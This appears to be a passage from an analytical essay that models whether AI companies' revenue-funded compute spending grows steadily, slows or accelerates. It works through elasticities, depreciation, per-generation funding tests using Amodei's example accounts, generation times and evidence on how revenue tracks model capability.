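Jafari and colleagues add a financial limit. They show that a company's capital can grow at most exponentially if lenders will supply only a fixed multiple of its existing capital, if borrowing is costly, and if profit has diminishing returns to capital. This result depends heavily on the assumption about profit. If profit can't rise faster than in proportion to capital, the case of ε above 1 is already excluded.

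Compute, revenue and the capability score all have the same asymptote date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. At ε = 1.3, that date is 3.0 years out. Whether growth is steady or decelerating, however, depends on the quantity measured. At ε = 1, compute grows at a constant percentage rate while the score's percentage growth rate falls. The terms "accelerating", "steady" and "decelerating" therefore refer here to compute and revenue, which have natural units.

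### Depreciation turns slow growth into a ceiling

So far compute has lasted forever. Real chips fail, or become so inefficient compared with newer ones that they aren't worth the electricity. If the company loses a fraction δ of its stock each year, the equation becomes

d*C*/d*t* = *G* *C*^ε − δ*C*

where *G* is the starting growth rate before losses. Purchases rise as *C*^ε but losses rise in proportion to *C*, so with ε below 1 the losses eventually catch up. Growth stops where the two are equal, at

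*C* = (*G*/δ)^(1/(1−ε))

If ε = 0.6, losses are 20 per cent a year, and compute initially grows at a threefold yearly pace after those losses, the ceiling is about 107 times the starting stock. The first tenfold increase takes 4.0 years, the second takes more than 38, and a third never happens. On a score that rises one point per tenfold increase in compute, the company gains about two points in total.

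Depreciation makes the loop much more self-limiting, because without it growth slows but never ends. Ord notes that diminishing returns alone can't stop growth in power-law models. Such models need a second term that starts small and becomes dominant. Depreciation is one such term, and it can stop growth even without a physical limit on chips or intelligence. The company in the example stops growing because it spends its whole compute budget on replacements.

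A company can raise its compute ceiling by spending a larger share of its revenue on compute. At ε = 0.6, doubling that share makes the ceiling 5.7 times as high but adds only about three quarters of a point.

Renting compute has a similar effect to depreciation, because the company has to pay again to keep the same compute when its contract ends. A set of five-year contracts that end at different times behaves roughly like a stock that loses 20 per cent a year. Shorter contracts raise the effective δ and lower the ceiling. The model therefore applies to companies that rent, such as Anthropic, as well as to those that own their chips.

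At ε = 1, depreciation only lowers the steady growth rate from *G* to *G* − δ. The company grows forever if its purchases exceed depreciation at the start, and shrinks forever if they fall short.

When ε is above 1, depreciation creates a minimum size below which a company loses compute faster than its revenue can replace it. Above that size, the company's growth accelerates. Jafari and colleagues reach this result with a similar equation for capital that also subtracts operating costs. At ε = 1.3, with the other numbers unchanged, the minimum is only about a five-hundredth of the starting stock, so a company already growing threefold a year is far above it. The minimum could matter much more for a start-up with high fixed costs.

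### The general condition for a feedback loop

The threshold at ε = 1 is a special case of a condition that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues give in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They represent AI progress as a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first helps produce the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, defined the same way as ε.

Elasticities multiply along a chain of arrows. If a 1 per cent rise in *X* raises *Y* by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in *Y* raises *Z* by 0.4 per cent, then a 1 per cent rise in *X* raises *Z* by 0.8 per cent. When the chain leads back to its starting point, the product of its elasticities is the strength of the loop. For a loop that starts from a stock such as compute, the strength is the percentage by which yearly additions to the stock rise when the stock rises by 1 per cent. If additions rise by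 more than 1 per cent, the stock's growth rate increases.

Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that the growth rate rises with the level while every outside input stays fixed. If the product is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls.

Their paper is mostly about AI that speeds up AI research, but the diagram also includes economic output, which they say can stand for the revenue of a single AI firm. The diagram therefore contains the revenue-funded compute loop. They assume that spending on new compute rises in proportion to revenue, as it does with the fixed share *s* in the model above, so the elasticity from revenue to new compute is 1. The loop accelerates by itself if the product of the other two elasticities, from compute to capability and from capability to revenue, is greater than 1. This product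 is the revenue elasticity ε.

An elasticity compares percentage changes, so it depends on how capability is scored. Under log-linear scaling, 1 per cent more compute adds the same number of points whether the score is 50 or 150, so the percentage gain, and therefore the elasticity, shrinks as the score rises. Cunningham and colleagues make the elasticity constant by defining capability as *e* raised to the power of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From a regression across models, they estimate that it is about 6.5, which means the index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

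One per cent more compute adds about 0.065 index points. If each point raises revenue by 10 per cent, an invented figure, revenue rises by about 0.6 per cent and the loop slows down. At 22 per cent per point, also invented, revenue rises by about 1.3 per cent and the loop speeds up. These are the decelerating and accelerating cases in the table of growth times.

The 6.5 figure is probably less reliable than it looks. A comparison across models can easily attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues set aside the evidence that those algorithms help larger models more. Their numerical test covers only the loop in which AI helps with research. They leave the economic loops for future work, so they don't estimate whether the revenue loop passes the threshold.

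Loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can pass the threshold together, since in Cunningham and colleagues' condition a strength of 0.6 from the compute loop and 0.5 from AI-assisted research would add up to 1.1. The addition comes from a wider growth model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

### Why exactly steady growth is a knife-edge

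Steady growth requires ε to be exactly 1, and nothing in the model makes it so. ε is the product of *a*, which depends on how much models gain from more compute, and *b*, which depends on what customers will pay and what rivals charge. These have largely separate causes, so their product would equal 1 only by coincidence. Economists call such a case a knife-edge, because the slightest change in ε in either direction leads to a different kind of growth.

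When ε is close to 1, though, growth can look steady for longer than a company's planning horizon, even if it is slowly decelerating or accelerating. At ε = 0.99 and the same threefold starting pace, the first two tenfold increases each take between 2.1 and 2.2 years. At ε = 1.01, the asymptote is 91 years away.

Somewhat larger differences in ε show up sooner. The second tenfold increase takes 3.0 years at ε = 0.9 and 1.5 years at ε = 1.1, where the asymptote is 9 years away. If an estimate of ε could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the wait could therefore vary by a factor of two, and we couldn't tell whether growth is speeding up. Ord warns that feedback loops in general have this problem, because their behaviour near the threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences and the available measurements are rough.

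Steady growth can also come from outside the loop. The model has so far kept the price of compute fixed. If chips instead improve about 1.4-fold a year and ε is below 1, the growth rate of compute approaches the chips' yearly rate of improvement divided by 1 − ε instead of falling to zero. At ε = 0.6 and without depreciation, growth that starts at threefold a year settles at about 2.3-fold a year. According to Ord, the economist Charles Jones explained long-run technological progress in the same way in 1995. New ideas get harder to find, but an exponentially growing population keeps technology growing exponentially.

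A company could therefore grow steadily for decades with ε well below 1, so smooth growth does not imply that ε = 1. The loop is still self-limiting in the sense that growth would fade if chips stopped improving.

A rising reinvestment share can hide a low ε for a shorter time. At ε = 0.6, each doubling of compute cuts the growth rate by 24 per cent, so a company must raise *s* by 32 per cent per doubling to keep its pace. Investors can fund that for a while, even with *s* above 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, and suggest that revenue in the diagram could instead stand for the whole budget, including money a company can raise from investors. That definition would describe the recent past better.

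The knife-edge depends on the assumption that revenue is a power law in compute. Ord objects that the result then comes mostly from this assumption, because other formulas allow growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in finite time. One example is d*C*/d*t* = *kC* ln *C*, where *k* is a constant. Ord finds this equation plausible when the factors *C* and ln *C* come from different sources.

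An AI company could conceivably fit that description. Suppose it sells a fixed fraction of its compute at a unit price proportional to the capability score. Revenue is then proportional to compute multiplied by that score, which rises with the logarithm of compute. If the score starts at 1 and gains one point per tenfold increase in compute, and the starting pace is again threefold, the first two tenfold increases take 1.5 and 0.8 years, the same as for ε = 1.3 to one decimal place. The third takes 0.6 years instead of 0.4. Later ones shorten so gradually that their total time has no limit, so there is no asymptote.

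Ord therefore argues that measurements over a limited range can't show whether growth is heading for an asymptote. The time to reach any level is the sum of the times for each small gain, and that total depends on how the loop behaves at sizes nobody has yet observed. An elasticity above 1 is evidence that growth will speed up over the measured range, but weaker evidence about the next tenfold increase.

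## Testing the loop with tenfold cost growth per model generation

AI companies train a frontier model, sell access to it, and then train a much more expensive one. We can therefore test the loop one generation at a time by asking whether each model earns enough to pay for its successor. We assume that training costs grow tenfold per generation, based on a 2024 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Decoder reported that Amodei thought the models of the time had cost about $100 million to train and expected the next ones to cost about $1 billion.

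### The accounts of a single model

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave a simplified version of an AI company's accounts. A company spends $1 billion training a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, which leaves a gross profit of $3 billion, or $2 billion after subtracting the model's own training cost. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion overall. The self-funded share, the part of the next generation's cost that gross profit covers, is 30 per cent.

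Amodei had used smaller numbers in 2025, on the Big Technology Podcast and then on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. In his example, a model trained for $100 million in 2023 earns $200 million in 2024, while the company spends $1 billion on its successor. The successor earns $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on the next model. The company loses $100 million, $800 million and $8 billion in successive years, although each model earns twice what it cost to train. The self-funded share is at most 20 per cent, because each model's revenue is a fifth of its successor's training cost and the example leaves out the cost of serving. Amodei called it a thought exercise and said the numbers were not Anthropic's.

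Both examples assume that a model pays back its own cost. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5. During the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, OpenAI earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference, for a gross profit of about $2 billion. In the four months before the launch, it had spent about $5 billion on research and development. GPT-5 therefore earned back about 40 per cent of that cost, whereas the model in Amodei's 2026 example earns back three times its cost.

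Part of the difference comes from what counts as a model's cost. Amodei counts only training, while the $5 billion includes salaries, failed experiments and work that later models will reuse. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But a company needs the other nine tenths to build its next model, so the wider definition seems better for studying the loop.

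The rest of the difference comes from how little time GPT-5 had to earn a profit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and at the same rate of profit GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion. If OpenAI spent at least as much on research after the launch as before it, GPT-5's gross profit covered at most 40 per cent of the work on its successors, which is fairly close to Amodei's 30 per cent.

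Anthropic's recent accounts look much healthier. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports an operating loss of only $1.26 billion and positive operating cash flow of $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's income thus nearly covered all its spending at the current scale, including the cost of training new models. These figures don't show whether the same income would cover a model generation that costs ten times as much, and Anthropic has already committed to compute bills far above its present revenue.

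### Whether profit covers the next step, and whether it will keep up

The coverage test is whether a company's current gross profit pays for its next model generation. The growth test is whether its revenue rises at least as fast as its costs from each generation to the next. Amodei's company fails the coverage test, but that alone doesn't show whether the loop will slow down.

The table continues Amodei's 2026 example for two more generations. Each model costs ten times as much as the last, and the cost of serving stays at a quarter of revenue. The dollar figures are the outside money the company needs for each new model.

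| Revenue growth per generation | $10 billion model | $100 billion model | $1,000 billion model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fourfold | 30% ($7bn) | 12% ($88bn) | 4.8% ($952bn) |
| Tenfold | 30% ($7bn) | 30% ($70bn) | 30% ($700bn) |
| Twentyfold | 30% ($7bn) | 60% ($40bn) | 120% (none) |

If revenue rises by a factor *m* per generation, the self-funded share changes by a factor of *m*/10, so it shrinks unless *m* is at least 10. At *m* = 12, a company that starts at 30 per cent would need seven more generations before its revenue covered the full cost of one.

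The three companies look fairly similar at first. For the first two new models, they need $95 billion, $77 billion and $47 billion from investors, and AI companies have already raised sums of roughly that size. They diverge at the third model, when one company needs a further $952 billion and another has $200 billion left over. An investor who looks only at today's losses has little chance of telling the companies apart.

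A company can also pass the coverage test but fail the growth test. Suppose gross profit covers 150 per cent of the next model's cost, and revenue then rises fourfold per generation. Coverage falls to 60 per cent for the following model and 24 per cent for the one after that. The company is profitable today, but its loop will eventually slow down.

Amodei's 2025 example passes the growth test because revenue and cost both rise tenfold. Amodei defended the revenue assumption on Cheeky Pint with a hypothetical drug company that is offered a model as good as a PhD student instead of one as good as a smart undergraduate. He said such customers often put the increase in value at about tenfold. The test can't be applied to the 2026 example, which describes only one generation.

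Anthropic failed a small version of the growth test in the third quarter of 2026, when its compute and infrastructure expense grew faster than its revenue. The ratio of revenue to that expense fell from 2.08 to 1.72, according to Sacra. Revenue grew 47 per cent, so the expense must have grown about 77 per cent. Some of the increase probably reflected the high price of Anthropic's short-term compute, which cost $5 billion, rather than a larger amount of compute.

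### What a company can do about a shortfall

The most obvious remedy is to raise money from investors, who often accept early losses in return for later profits. Sevilla and colleagues give the example of Uber, which built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. But if revenue and cost both rise tenfold with each generation, the shortfall also rises tenfold instead of ending as Uber's losses did, and investors get their money back only if the company eventually stops scaling up.

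Amodei expects that to happen. Compute is growing about threefold a year, and he told Patel that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year with advanced AI, so compute can't outgrow it forever. Once a new model costs no more than the last, the $3 billion gross profit in the 2026 example would cover another $1 billion model three times over. On Cheeky Pint, Amodei also described a worse outcome, in which models stop improving and the company has wasted its last and largest training budget. In both cases, the company becomes profitable because the loop has stopped growing.

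A company with $3 billion can also take a smaller step and train a model three times as expensive as its last, without any investors. Under log-linear scaling, that model gains 0.48 of a point, compared with one point for the $10 billion model. This is almost half the improvement for 30 per cent of the cost, but the company could fall behind a rival that takes the full step.

The company can also wait, but saving $10 billion at $3 billion a year would take three years and four months, if revenue held up for that long. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months, which suggests that revenue often wouldn't hold up.

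A separate question is how fast a company would want to scale if money were no constraint. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) modelled a monopolist whose customers each pay only once its LLM reaches some minimum quality. The profit-maximising growth in training spending then depends on how these minimums are distributed and how fast chips and algorithms improve. Using Epoch AI's estimates, they found an upper limit of 4.1-fold yearly growth under their default assumption, or 7.6-fold if the price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality.

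Hao and Merrill compare these limits with a fivefold yearly rise in training compute and conclude that, under the default assumption, companies are scaling too fast. However, their limits apply to dollars, while the fivefold figure is for arithmetic operations. Chips improve each year to give about 1.37 times as many operations per dollar, so spending grows only about 3.6-fold, which is within the default limit. Their warning about chips is stronger, because if chips stopped improving, fivefold growth in compute would require fivefold growth in spending, which exceeds even the most generous limit in that case, 4.7-fold. Because these are only upper limits, spending growth below them could still be too fast.

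### A rule for a loop that pays for itself

Suppose a company takes no outside money and spends a fixed fraction of each generation's revenue on the next generation. Its spending then rises by the same factor as its revenue did one generation earlier. If revenue tripled, spending triples.

Revenue rises for two reasons. If spending has just risen by a factor *G*, the extra compute multiplies revenue by *G*^ε, where ε is the revenue elasticity. Background revenue growth multiplies it by *h*, the factor by which revenue would have grown over the generation with flat spending. The next rise in spending is therefore

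*G*(next) = *h* × *G*^ε

For example, suppose spending has just risen tenfold, with ε = 0.6 and *h* = 2.5. The extra compute multiplies revenue by 4 and background growth multiplies it by 2.5, so revenue rises tenfold and the company can afford another tenfold step. It can keep doing this as long as ε and *h* stay the same.

Background growth includes everything that raises revenue without extra spending, such as cheaper chips, better algorithms and customers starting to use what models can already do.

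The table starts the same loop from different places, always with ε = 0.6.

| Rise in spending | *h* = 2.5, slow start | *h* = 2.5, fast start | *h* = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 3.0 | 30 | 10 |
| Second | 4.8 | 19 | 4.0 |
| Third | 6.4 | 15 | 2.3 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 13 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 8.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Long run | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

With *h* = 2.5 the rises approach 9.9 whether they start above or below it. In general, for any ε below 1, setting *G*(next) equal to *G* gives the long-run value

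*G* = *h*^(1/(1−ε))

On a logarithmic scale, the distance from this value shrinks to ε times its previous size each generation. Most of the adjustment takes about three generations at ε = 0.6 but more than ten at ε = 0.9.

So if *h* is constant and above 1, every ε below 1 leads to steady growth. The condition from Cunningham and colleagues is a knife-edge because it holds every outside input fixed, which here means *h* = 1. In the continuous model, steady growth from cheaper chips is a special case in which falling chip prices are the only source of background growth.

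In the slow-start column, growth accelerates for several generations even though ε is only 0.6, because it is catching up with the level set by background growth. A company whose spending growth went from threefold to eightfold per generation might well mistake this catching up for a self-accelerating loop.

To keep up tenfold growth per generation, a company needs *h* = 10^(1−ε):

| ε | Background growth needed per generation |
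|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 |

This is the same as the growth test, since revenue then rises by *h* × 10^ε = 10. At ε = 0.6, the loop turns 2.5-fold background growth into tenfold growth, but it also amplifies errors in *h*. If *h* is 2 instead of 2.5, the long-run rise is only 5.7-fold, and if *h* is 3, it is 15.6-fold.

### What happens without background growth

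With *h* = 1 and ε = 0.6, spending rises by a smaller factor each generation, as the last column of the first table in this derivation shows. Including the initial tenfold rise, these factors multiply to a limit of 316 times the starting level, which adds 2.5 points to a score that gains one point per tenfold increase. Spending has a ceiling because the company pays for all of each generation's compute anew, as if its old compute had worn out.

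A leader in that position would also lose its advantage in compute. Fogelson and colleagues note that if revenue stops growing fast enough with compute, the compute gap between the largest models and cheaper ones may shrink. That could make customers even less willing to pay extra for the largest.

For a single company, *h* could even be below 1. Patel suggested to Amodei that a company which stopped training new models would keep its margins for only a couple of months. Amodei agreed that a company serving only its current models would fall behind and lose its demand. *h* describes a milder case, in which a company keeps its spending flat but still trains new models and benefits from better algorithms. Its revenue would still fall if rivals took customers faster than the market grew. At *h* = 0.8 and ε = 0.6, the self-funded company's spending would eventually shrink by 43 per cent per generation.

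### What happens when ε is 1 or more

At ε = 1 the rule becomes *G*(next) = *h* × *G*. With *h* = 1, the growth factor stays constant. With *h* = 1.2, a tenfold rise is followed by rises of 12-fold, 14-fold and 17-fold, so growth accelerates even though ε has not passed 1. With *h* = 0.9, the rises shrink to 9-fold, 8.1-fold and 7.3-fold.

When ε is above 1, each rise in spending leads to a proportionally larger one. With ε = 1.3 and no background growth, a tenfold rise is followed by rises of 20-fold, 49-fold and 157-fold. A company that began with a $1 billion model would be spending about $10 trillion on one model after the first three of these four rises. The fourth would bring that to about $1,500 trillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year, so ε would have to fall before then.

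Even so, ε above 1 doesn't guarantee acceleration if background growth works against the company. Suppose ε = 1.3 but *h* = 0.5, because rivals would take half the company's revenue if it kept spending flat. If its spending has just risen fivefold, the next rises are 4.1-fold and 3.1-fold. To avoid this decline, its spending must already be rising at least slightly more than tenfold per generation. That might give a large, well-funded company a lasting advantage over smaller ones with equally good models.

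### Why acceleration need not lead to an asymptote

In the continuous model, compute reaches infinity in finite time when ε is above 1. Ord showed in August 2026 that this result depends on allowing the loop to run infinitely fast. Ord's paper is about AI systems that help build their successors, but its mathematics applies to feedback loops generally.

Ord first treats a feedback loop as a series of separate turns. Each turn adds a finite amount, so the total after any finite number of turns is also finite, however large the gains become. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate proportional to its own square reaches a vertical asymptote at a finite time. If it instead adds its own square once per turn, it grows roughly as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the quantity remains finite at every turn.

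To turn this into a statement about dates, Ord brings in the generation time, which is how long one turn takes. In the revenue-funded compute loop, it is the time from paying for one model generation to paying for the next. An asymptote then requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all those turns must add up without limit.

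Shrinking generation times matter much more than growing gains in producing an asymptote. If successive turns take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains. There is one if the turns take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because the total is 2 years, even if each turn adds only one unit. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers design faster chips and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

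Nothing similar seems possible in the revenue loop. Amodei says it takes a year or two to build and reserve data centres. Companies also need time to train the model, and large customers take time to approve and install it. Better AI may shorten all these steps, but it seems unlikely that a company could build a data centre, use it and collect the revenue in a day. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is also particularly likely in AI research, although some parts of that loop take only seconds.

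With ε = 1.3 and a starting pace of threefold a year, spending in the continuous model becomes infinite at 3.0 years. If each generation instead takes one year and *h* = 1, spending rises 3-fold in the first year, 4.2-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, reaching 80 times its starting level. That acceleration is still dangerously fast for anyone trying to finance it, and by the fifth year spending has grown about 20,000-fold, but it remains finite at every date.

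Doubling times can hide this distinction. In the same example, spending doubles about every 7.6 months at first and every 3.4 months by the fourth year, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero, while the generation time stays at one year. Ord therefore recommends that AI companies report their generation times, and warns that rising growth rates do not by themselves indicate an asymptote. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and continued that way, the quantity would accelerate forever without reaching an asymptote.

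Ord also describes a temporary acceleration, in which each turn multiplies capability by the same factor but turns get shorter. The yearly growth rate rises until the generation time reaches its minimum. Growth then stays exponential at that fast rate, and eventually flattens as capability approaches some limit.

In the revenue loop with ε below 1, however, shorter generations would bring the company to its long-run growth rate sooner but would not raise that rate, because each generation would also leave less time for background growth. Suppose that revenue would grow 2.5-fold over two years with flat spending, and ε = 0.6. With two-year generations, spending rises 9.9-fold per generation, or about 3.1-fold a year. With one-year generations, background growth is 1.58-fold per generation, and spending still rises about 3.1-fold a year. If faster turnover also improved the algorithms, *h*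 would rise, and so would growth.

### How long a tenfold step takes

At a constant yearly growth factor *g*, a tenfold step takes 1/log₁₀ *g* years, which is 2.1 years for threefold growth and 1.7 years for fourfold growth.

Several published trends lie in or near this range. Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and that the figure rises about threefold a year. At a fixed cost per gigawatt, spending also triples, so each tenfold step takes 2.1 years. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold yearly growth in the total number of AI chips, which gives 1.9 years per step. Gundlach and colleagues assume that spending grows 3.6-fold a year, which gives 1.8 years. If compute grows fourfold a year while chips improve 1.4-fold, spending grows 2.9-fold and each step takes 2.2 years.

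Amodei's stylised companies take a tenfold step every year, about twice as fast as these trends, which makes the self-funded share look smaller. If the $1 billion model in the 2026 example kept earning $3 billion of gross profit a year for 2.1 years, it would cover 63 per cent of its successor's cost rather than 30 per cent. Over 1.7 years it would cover 50 per cent. These figures are generous because a model rarely stays competitive for two years, but a company can keep much of the revenue by releasing improved versions between its largest training runs.

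Converting generations to years also makes the required background growth easier to judge. At ε = 0.6, a self-funded company that wants to triple its spending every year needs revenue that would grow by 55 per cent a year even if spending stayed flat. To quadruple its spending every year, it needs 74 per cent.

The rule also lets a company wait for revenue before it spends, whereas a real company must order data centres a year or two ahead, which is most of a generation. In an example Amodei gave Patel, a company expects its revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and buys $1 trillion a year of compute to match. If revenue reaches only $800 billion, or grows only fivefold a year, the company goes bankrupt. Amodei said Anthropic therefore buys less compute than it would need if tenfold growth continued, and accepts that it may have to turn customers away.

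## Working out how revenue must respond to capability

If each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by one step, each step must multiply revenue by ten for the revenue elasticity ε to reach 1. The table shows ε over successive tenfold increases in compute for five possible relations between capability and revenue. The rows on task length are based on the assumption that tenfold compute triples the length of the tasks a model can complete, which comes from comparing METR's trend with growth in effective compute.

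| How revenue responds to capability | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each step adds what the original model earned | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In proportion to task length | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| In proportion to the square of task length | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Jumps twentyfold at the second step, otherwise flat | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Multiplies by 2, then 4, then 8 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

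ε exceeds 1 within three steps only in the case of the sudden jump, and even there it averages 0.43. Under the relation in the last row, ε would reach 1.2 at the fourth step.

### Whether longer tasks are worth more per hour

The naive reading that Ben West described in Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread assumes that people earn a constant hourly wage, which makes revenue proportional to task length. Then ε is 0.48 if ten times as much compute triples task length, and about 0.15 if, as the loss formula implies, it raises task length only 1.4-fold.

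Long tasks could command a higher hourly rate because fewer people can do them well, but the premium would have to be enormous for ε to reach 1. Each tripling of length would have to multiply the price of a task by ten, and so the hourly rate by 3.3. A customer who pays $50 an hour for one-hour tasks would have to pay about $170 an hour for three-hour tasks, $560 for nine-hour tasks and $1,850 for 27-hour tasks. Very few experienced professionals earn 37 times as much per hour as beginners.

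A better argument for a premium is that handing over work takes time. Suppose a person spends 15 minutes explaining each task to a model and checking the result. A 20-minute task then saves 5 minutes and a 40-minute task saves 25, so doubling the task length multiplies the saving by five. But going from 4 hours to 8 raises the saving from 225 minutes to 465, only slightly more than double. If customers pay in proportion to the time saved, ε in this example is above 1 only for tasks shorter than about 29 minutes, and the best models passed that length some time ago. The premium would last longer if better models also needed less checking.

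Revenue may not even rise in proportion to capability. A model that completes one ten-hour task saves the same wages as a model that completes ten one-hour tasks. Being able to do the longer task adds value only if nobody could have split the work into shorter pieces.

Token prices show no sign of a growing premium either. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. It found that companies with closed models tend to launch each new one at about the price of its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet cost the same per token. The average price customers paid per token stayed fairly flat through 2025, although the models they used improved a great deal. Longer tasks can still bring in more money because they use more tokens, but that revenue comes from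 higher volume, which takes more compute to serve.

### Thresholds where a new kind of work becomes possible

Revenue may instead jump when models become good enough for a particular kind of work. An agent that gets half its tasks wrong can waste more of a programmer's time than it saves, so a moderate improvement in reliability might turn a product that few people want into one that many will pay for.

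You and Bye see the launch of ChatGPT as an earlier threshold like the one coding agents may have crossed around the release of Opus 4.5. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 brought the company's annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, more than ten times as much. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

Even the jump to ChatGPT doesn't clearly imply an ε above 1, because GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. If GPT-3 earned $50 million a year, revenue rose twentyfold, and attributing all of the growth to compute gives an ε of only about 0.7. ε would have been above 1 only if GPT-3 earned less than about $14 million a year.

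Some evidence suggests that customers notice when a model first makes a kind of work feasible. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, tracked how long new users kept using each model. About 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in their fifth month. Users who started later left much faster. According to the study, the early users had a problem no previous model could solve, and built their software around the first one that could. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal early group and, on this account, were never the first to solve such a problem.

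The evidence for sudden jumps in total demand is weaker. Programming grew from about 11 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over 50 per cent late that year, but the rise was steady and most of it came before Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues looked for unusual increases in total token use after major model releases in 2025 and found only one, after xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free for a time. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, it took users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one. But OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and these data end only weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared.

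Thresholds also make ε hard to measure. Suppose revenue triples at a threshold and then stays flat until the next one, which takes ten times the compute. Then ε is 1.6 over the doubling of compute that contains the jump, 0.48 over the whole tenfold increase, and zero over any range between the two thresholds.

For ε to average 1, later thresholds must also add much more revenue than earlier ones. If each threshold takes ten times as much compute as the last, each new kind of work has to bring in nine times as much revenue as all the previous kinds combined. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion a year, so the next threshold would have to add about $900 billion. You and Bye suggest that the next thresholds could be agents that can take on large projects or automate office work well beyond coding. Those markets might be large enough for one such step, but the source of the $9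 trillion needed for the step after that is less clear.

### What would support super-exponential value

Altman's claim that value is super-exponential in intelligence means that ε rises with each step, as in the last row of the table. A low ε today therefore can't refute it. A fair test needs at least three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and data on customers' total spending on each kind of model at the same date. The claim holds over that range if spending rises by a larger factor at the second step than at the first.

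Demirer and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this test using prices. They compared the prices of 152 models in December 2025 with scores on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis builds from eight tests. Each extra point went with a price about 3.9 per cent higher, so price rose roughly exponentially with measured intelligence. The logarithm of price followed a roughly straight line, without the upward bend that Altman's claim would lead us to expect.

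Price also rises fairly slowly with the index score. At 3.9 per cent a point, a tenfold rise in price takes 59 points, and the best models at the time scored only a little over 70. Price alone would give an ε of 1 only if a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by those 59 points.

However, this is a weak test. The index alone explained only 10 per cent of the variation in log prices, and models with similar scores differed in price up to a hundredfold. Price also doesn't measure how much customers buy, or how much more the model is worth to them than they pay.

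The quantities sold don't support Altman's claim either. About 90 per cent of the tokens sold on OpenRouter came from models that scored 60 or less, whereas we would expect customers to concentrate on the best models if every extra point were worth much more than the last. The models they used had an average score of 51 for programming but only 32 for translation, where they paid $0.17 per million input tokens. For many uses, customers seem unwilling to pay for intelligence beyond a certain level. Altman could still be right about work that no model could do in 2025, such as original scientific research, because these data contain no prices for it.

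### Better models and more copies

The analysis so far covers only compute used to improve the model. A company can also use compute to run more copies of it, and Epoch AI argues that doing both gives increasing returns, a property it calls "train once, deploy many".

The argument uses a formula for output, such as lines of code of a given quality, with *T* for training compute and *I* for inference compute. It makes two assumptions:

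- Doubling *I* doubles output, because the company can run twice as many copies of the same model.
- A company can reduce *I* by a factor of *x*^*c* without losing output if it multiplies *T* by *x*. For example, it can train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one.

Output is then proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. Epoch AI earlier estimated *c* at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, doubling the number of copies doubles output, and so does doubling training compute. A company that doubles its whole stock of compute therefore gets four times the output, and one with ten times the compute gets a hundred times the output.

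Training compute and inference compute can be traded for each other only over a limited range, usually a few factors of ten. Epoch AI shows that increasing returns don't require an unlimited range as long as a company increases both kinds of compute together. But the increasing returns must end eventually, because even the most efficient model needs some minimum compute to produce a token, and beyond some point extra training no longer improves performance on a given task.

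A *c* of 1 is also a strong assumption about capability, because it means that ten times the training compute makes every inference chip ten times as productive. If productivity per chip only tripled, as task length does, *c* would be 0.48 and doubling all compute would multiply output by 2.8.

### How falling prices reduce the gain

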